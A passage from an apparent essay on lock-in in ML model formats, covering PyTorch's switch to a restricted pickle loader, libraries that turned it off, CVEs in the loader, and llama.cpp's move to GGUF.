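The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing as a recent example of the danger an intern at ByteDance who had reportedly sabotaged large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved models. The developer predicted that ordinary weights files would load as before, files containing whole networks would fail, and files containing NumPy arrays or unusual kinds of tensor would need extra approvals.

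### What the new default broke

Kellas and colleagues measured the problem on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle files, and could examine 1,426 of them. Without running the files, they listed the functions each one would use and compared them with the approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), the loader would refuse at least one model. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, roughly a fifth of all downloads of pickle-only repositories.

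The 15.4% may overstate how many models became unusable, because a repository was counted even if the loader refused only one of its files. Many of the refused functions came from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. In some of the 219 repositories, the loader may have refused only a file of training settings and accepted the weights.

The other 1,207 repositories are more informative about lock-in. They used pickle but contained nothing that the restricted loader rejects, so pickle's flexibility can't be why they still used it. Their publishers probably saved the weights with PyTorch's usual function and never converted them. This supports David's account for most pickle models, while Liebowitz and Margolis are partly right about the 15% where pickle did something its replacement couldn't.

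They could also reply that the restricted loader made conversion less urgent. If 85% of these repositories can load with it on, a publisher gains little by issuing new files. That argument holds only if the restricted loader is secure and people leave it on.

The 219 repositories used only 36 different refused functions, so PyTorch could in principle have approved them all. But a function on the standard list is available to every file, including an attacker's. Kellas and colleagues propose giving each library its own list. Their tool, PickleBall, reads a library's source code, works out which functions its models should need, and blocks everything else. If a harmless-looking file refers to something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

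PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. It added about 2.6% to loading time. PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models, but the test favoured PickleBall's tailored lists because the researchers chose libraries that add their own object types. They also had to edit some libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them, so someone would have to maintain the lists as those libraries change.

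### Libraries that turned the protection off

When version 2.6 came out, library developers whose models no longer loaded could clean up their files, approve the missing items, or turn the protection off, which took the least work.

Several public proposals turned the protection off. For fairseq, Meta's toolkit for translation and speech models, vviitani-amd proposed this so that the code would keep "working in the same way as previously". For AudioCraft, Meta's library for generating sound, aiknownc reported that models failed to load and proposed turning the protection off everywhere except in one file that already had it on. *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025) made a similar change in a copy of the speech library Coqui TTS. The software collection Nixpkgs patched another developer's library in the same way (*python3Packages.torchsnapshot*). These people were trying to fix programs that worked in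 2.5 and failed in 2.6, not to weaken security.

The language-processing library flair illustrates the difficulty of changing a convention. Its models use functions that aren't on the approved list, so its developers turned the protection off. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) shows that a malicious model can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loads it through flair's language-model class, even with the newest PyTorch. HiddenLayer rated the flaw 8.4 out of 10. It contacted the project in December 2025, tried again in February, then published its report on February 26, 2026, when flair's latest version was still vulnerable.

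A person who uses flair may never see the setting, because it is inside the library. The new default required a choice between safety and compatibility. Often a library developer who needed to stop complaints made that choice, while the user carried the risk. PyTorch lets a deployer override the libraries' choices and force the protection on for a whole program, but the affected models then stop loading again.

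Other developers did the extra work. NVIDIA's Megatron, a library for training very large models, registers its own types on the approved list, according to NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*. It uses an even more restrictive loader for one kind of saved data. ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes a change that turns on the protection in two scripts when the PyTorch version supports it.

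There seems to be no count of how many libraries took each approach. The examples of developers turning the protection off come from searches for such cases, so they don't show that this was the usual response.

### Flaws in the loader itself

Some people who had turned the protection on were also at risk. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published on April 18, describes a flaw that let a malicious file run code through the restricted loader in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 had already fixed it. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's security documentation treated this mode as safe, so people were using it to protect themselves.

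The developers of vLLM had repaired an earlier flaw by turning on PyTorch's restricted loader, but the repair turned out not to work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of vLLM's advisory, rates the severity of the remaining problem 9.8 out of 10.

Upgrading isn't always easy. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't move to PyTorch 2.6 reported a series of errors after trying to copy ten changes into the older version. Someone replied that fixing such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw didn't matter to anyone who avoided untrusted models. Avoiding untrusted models is sound advice, but it removes most of the reason for having a restricted loader, which PyTorch's own warning had recommended for files that people don't fully control.

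In October 2025, PyTorch documented the loader's limits. The loader doesn't stop files designed to crash a program or exhaust its resources, and it may not prevent every case of memory corruption. Three months later, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) recorded such a case, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code even with the protection on. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, and the record listed no known attacks as of January 30.

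Fixes also reach people slowly when they get PyTorch from a third party, such as a Linux distribution. In June 2026, Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2026-24747* still listed its packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable. Version 1.13.1 also predates the change of default.

The restricted loader is still useful despite these flaws, because an attacker has to find a bug in it, whereas the ordinary loader runs hostile code by design. But a safeguard that has to interpret a format capable of running code will probably need more repairs than a format that never had that ability, which is a good reason to convert files even if they already load safely.

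### Why llama.cpp could break its format

llama.cpp adopted GGUF in August 2023 and dropped its older format without anything like PyTorch's 27 months of preparation. People with older files had to convert them or download new ones. The break was more complete than PyTorch's, since it affected every existing file and not just the minority that used unusual functions.

llama.cpp's format was easier to change than PyTorch's, probably mainly because llama.cpp's files are mostly converted copies. If one stopped working, somebody could make another from the original. A PyTorch file may itself be the original, and its publisher may have left the project years ago. It also helped that llama.cpp had only a few maintainers, who could agree on a change quickly, although PyTorch's core developers are a fairly small group too.

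llama.cpp's developers also controlled both ends of the process. They wrote the program that made the files and the main program that read them, so they could change both together. PyTorch's load function reads whatever thousands of other programs have saved, including objects that PyTorch's developers have never seen.

Timing also mattered. llama.cpp's users were used to replacing files after several formats in five months, and few companies depended on it yet. In Arthur's terms, the change came while there were still few earlier adopters. There seems to be no published estimate of how many files the move made obsolete or how much time people spent replacing them, so the change was fast but may still have taken a lot of work.

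GGUF's extensible metadata made another breaking change less necessary. One would also be harder now, because many more files and programs depend on the format.

### What has to be replaced

The cost of changing a convention depends mostly on where people have stored it. A format is in files, a template is in text, and a model's response to a marker is in its weights:

| Convention | What a change requires | What remains afterwards |
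|---|---|---|
| Weights format | Saving the same numbers in a new file | Old copies in repositories |
| Publisher's Python code | Adding the architecture to a library | Repositories that still point to the old code |
| Chat template | Editing a text file | Copies in GGUF files and on users' computers |
| How software encodes marker text from outside | Changing the tokenizer's settings or the engine | Older versions of the software |
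| Which special tokens mark a turn | Training the model, plus a new tokenizer and template | Models built on the old version |
| Which role wins a conflict | Training the model | Models that learned another ranking |
| What a model card contains | Publishers writing more | Cards that nobody maintains |

Re-saving weights takes little work because the numbers don't have to change. The main complications are the risk of opening the pickle file once and the possibility that a file containing a whole network will need the library that made it. Compressing a model, which does lose information, is a separate step.

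Correcting a template takes even less work, but it doesn't change existing copies. A GGUF file that a re-publisher made last year will still contain the old template, and the original publisher may not know that the file exists. A deployer can override the template, but has to learn about the problem first.

For special tokens and roles, the model is like David's typist. An engine can start writing a different marker at any time, just as a manufacturer could fit different keys, but a model that learned the old marker won't respond to the new one in the same way. Developers therefore adapt their software to the models people already use. Unlike typists, though, publishers can start again and regularly do. A publisher who is about to tune a new model can choose new markers with little extra training. The remaining obstacle is other people's software, which may be written for the familiar markers.

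Changing how software encodes marker text is much easier than changing the markers, since it doesn't alter the model's weights. Yet nearly every tokenizer still has the unsafe default. Among these conventions, this default is the best candidate for what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, an inferior outcome that would be worth the effort to fix. They doubted that such outcomes persist. The default may not qualify, because separate encoding also has drawbacks, but a lack of incentive seems a likelier reason that it hasn't changed.

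A publisher can add a section on risks to a model card without breaking any program or waiting for other publishers. Cards stay empty because filling them in takes time and mainly helps other people. This is a problem of incentives rather than lock-in, so a new card format wouldn't fix it.

According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, unless the gain from a new technology exceeds the cost of switching, keeping the old one is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody has a reason to switch alone. A reformer can therefore lower the cost, raise the gain or remove the option of keeping the old technology.

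### Which levers have worked

Changing a default takes away the option of doing nothing. The restricted loader was available for 27 months before the default changed, and the fairseq and AudioCraft proposals came only afterwards, when developers could no longer ignore it. Tokenizers have had no such change, and the option to split special tokens is still off almost everywhere. A new default works well for people with no strong preference, but it has less effect where a library has to choose for them, as flair did.

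Warnings helped developers who could act on them. In September 2024, a developer of DeePMD-kit, software for simulating molecules, found that the restricted loader could not load the project's files. njzjz (2024) traced this to NumPy values in the saved data, including the learning rate. Within two days, the project changed how it saved files. It left the stricter loading for later, so that new files would already be compatible when it took effect.

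A warning can also lead to a change that doesn't improve security. DeepSpeed's *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* quotes PyTorch's warning and sets the parameters explicitly in the training library, but any explicit setting silences the warning, including "off". Later requests to restore the old behaviour suggest that some users missed six months of warnings or weren't persuaded by them.

Automatic conversion reduces the publisher's work to a single click, but someone still has to accept the change. Hugging Face's safetensors tool seems to have made a big difference for owners who still monitored their models, but most of its proposals went unanswered, and the old pickle copies usually remained.

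Refusing to load old files is the strongest way to change a convention, and the easiest to get wrong. *Force weights_only (before fully breaking pickle files anyway)* was an intermediate step toward refusal in text-generation-inference, Hugging Face's inference server. Refusal worked for llama.cpp because its users could get new files and had few other programs to turn to. It worked less well for PyTorch because the error message includes instructions for bypassing it. Removing that workaround would have made 219 of the sampled repositories harder to use, and some people would probably have kept using an old version of PyTorch, with its other flaws.

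Better performance gives people a reason to switch besides security. PyTorch (2026) credits the spread of safetensors to two features: programs can load it directly from disk, and it can't run code. Most of the remaining repairs, such as a sandbox for templates, don't improve performance.

The same release, PyTorch 2.13 from July 2026, lets the standard load function open safetensors files without a separate library, which makes loading models slightly easier. But PyTorch still saves in pickle by default, so new pickle files will keep appearing.
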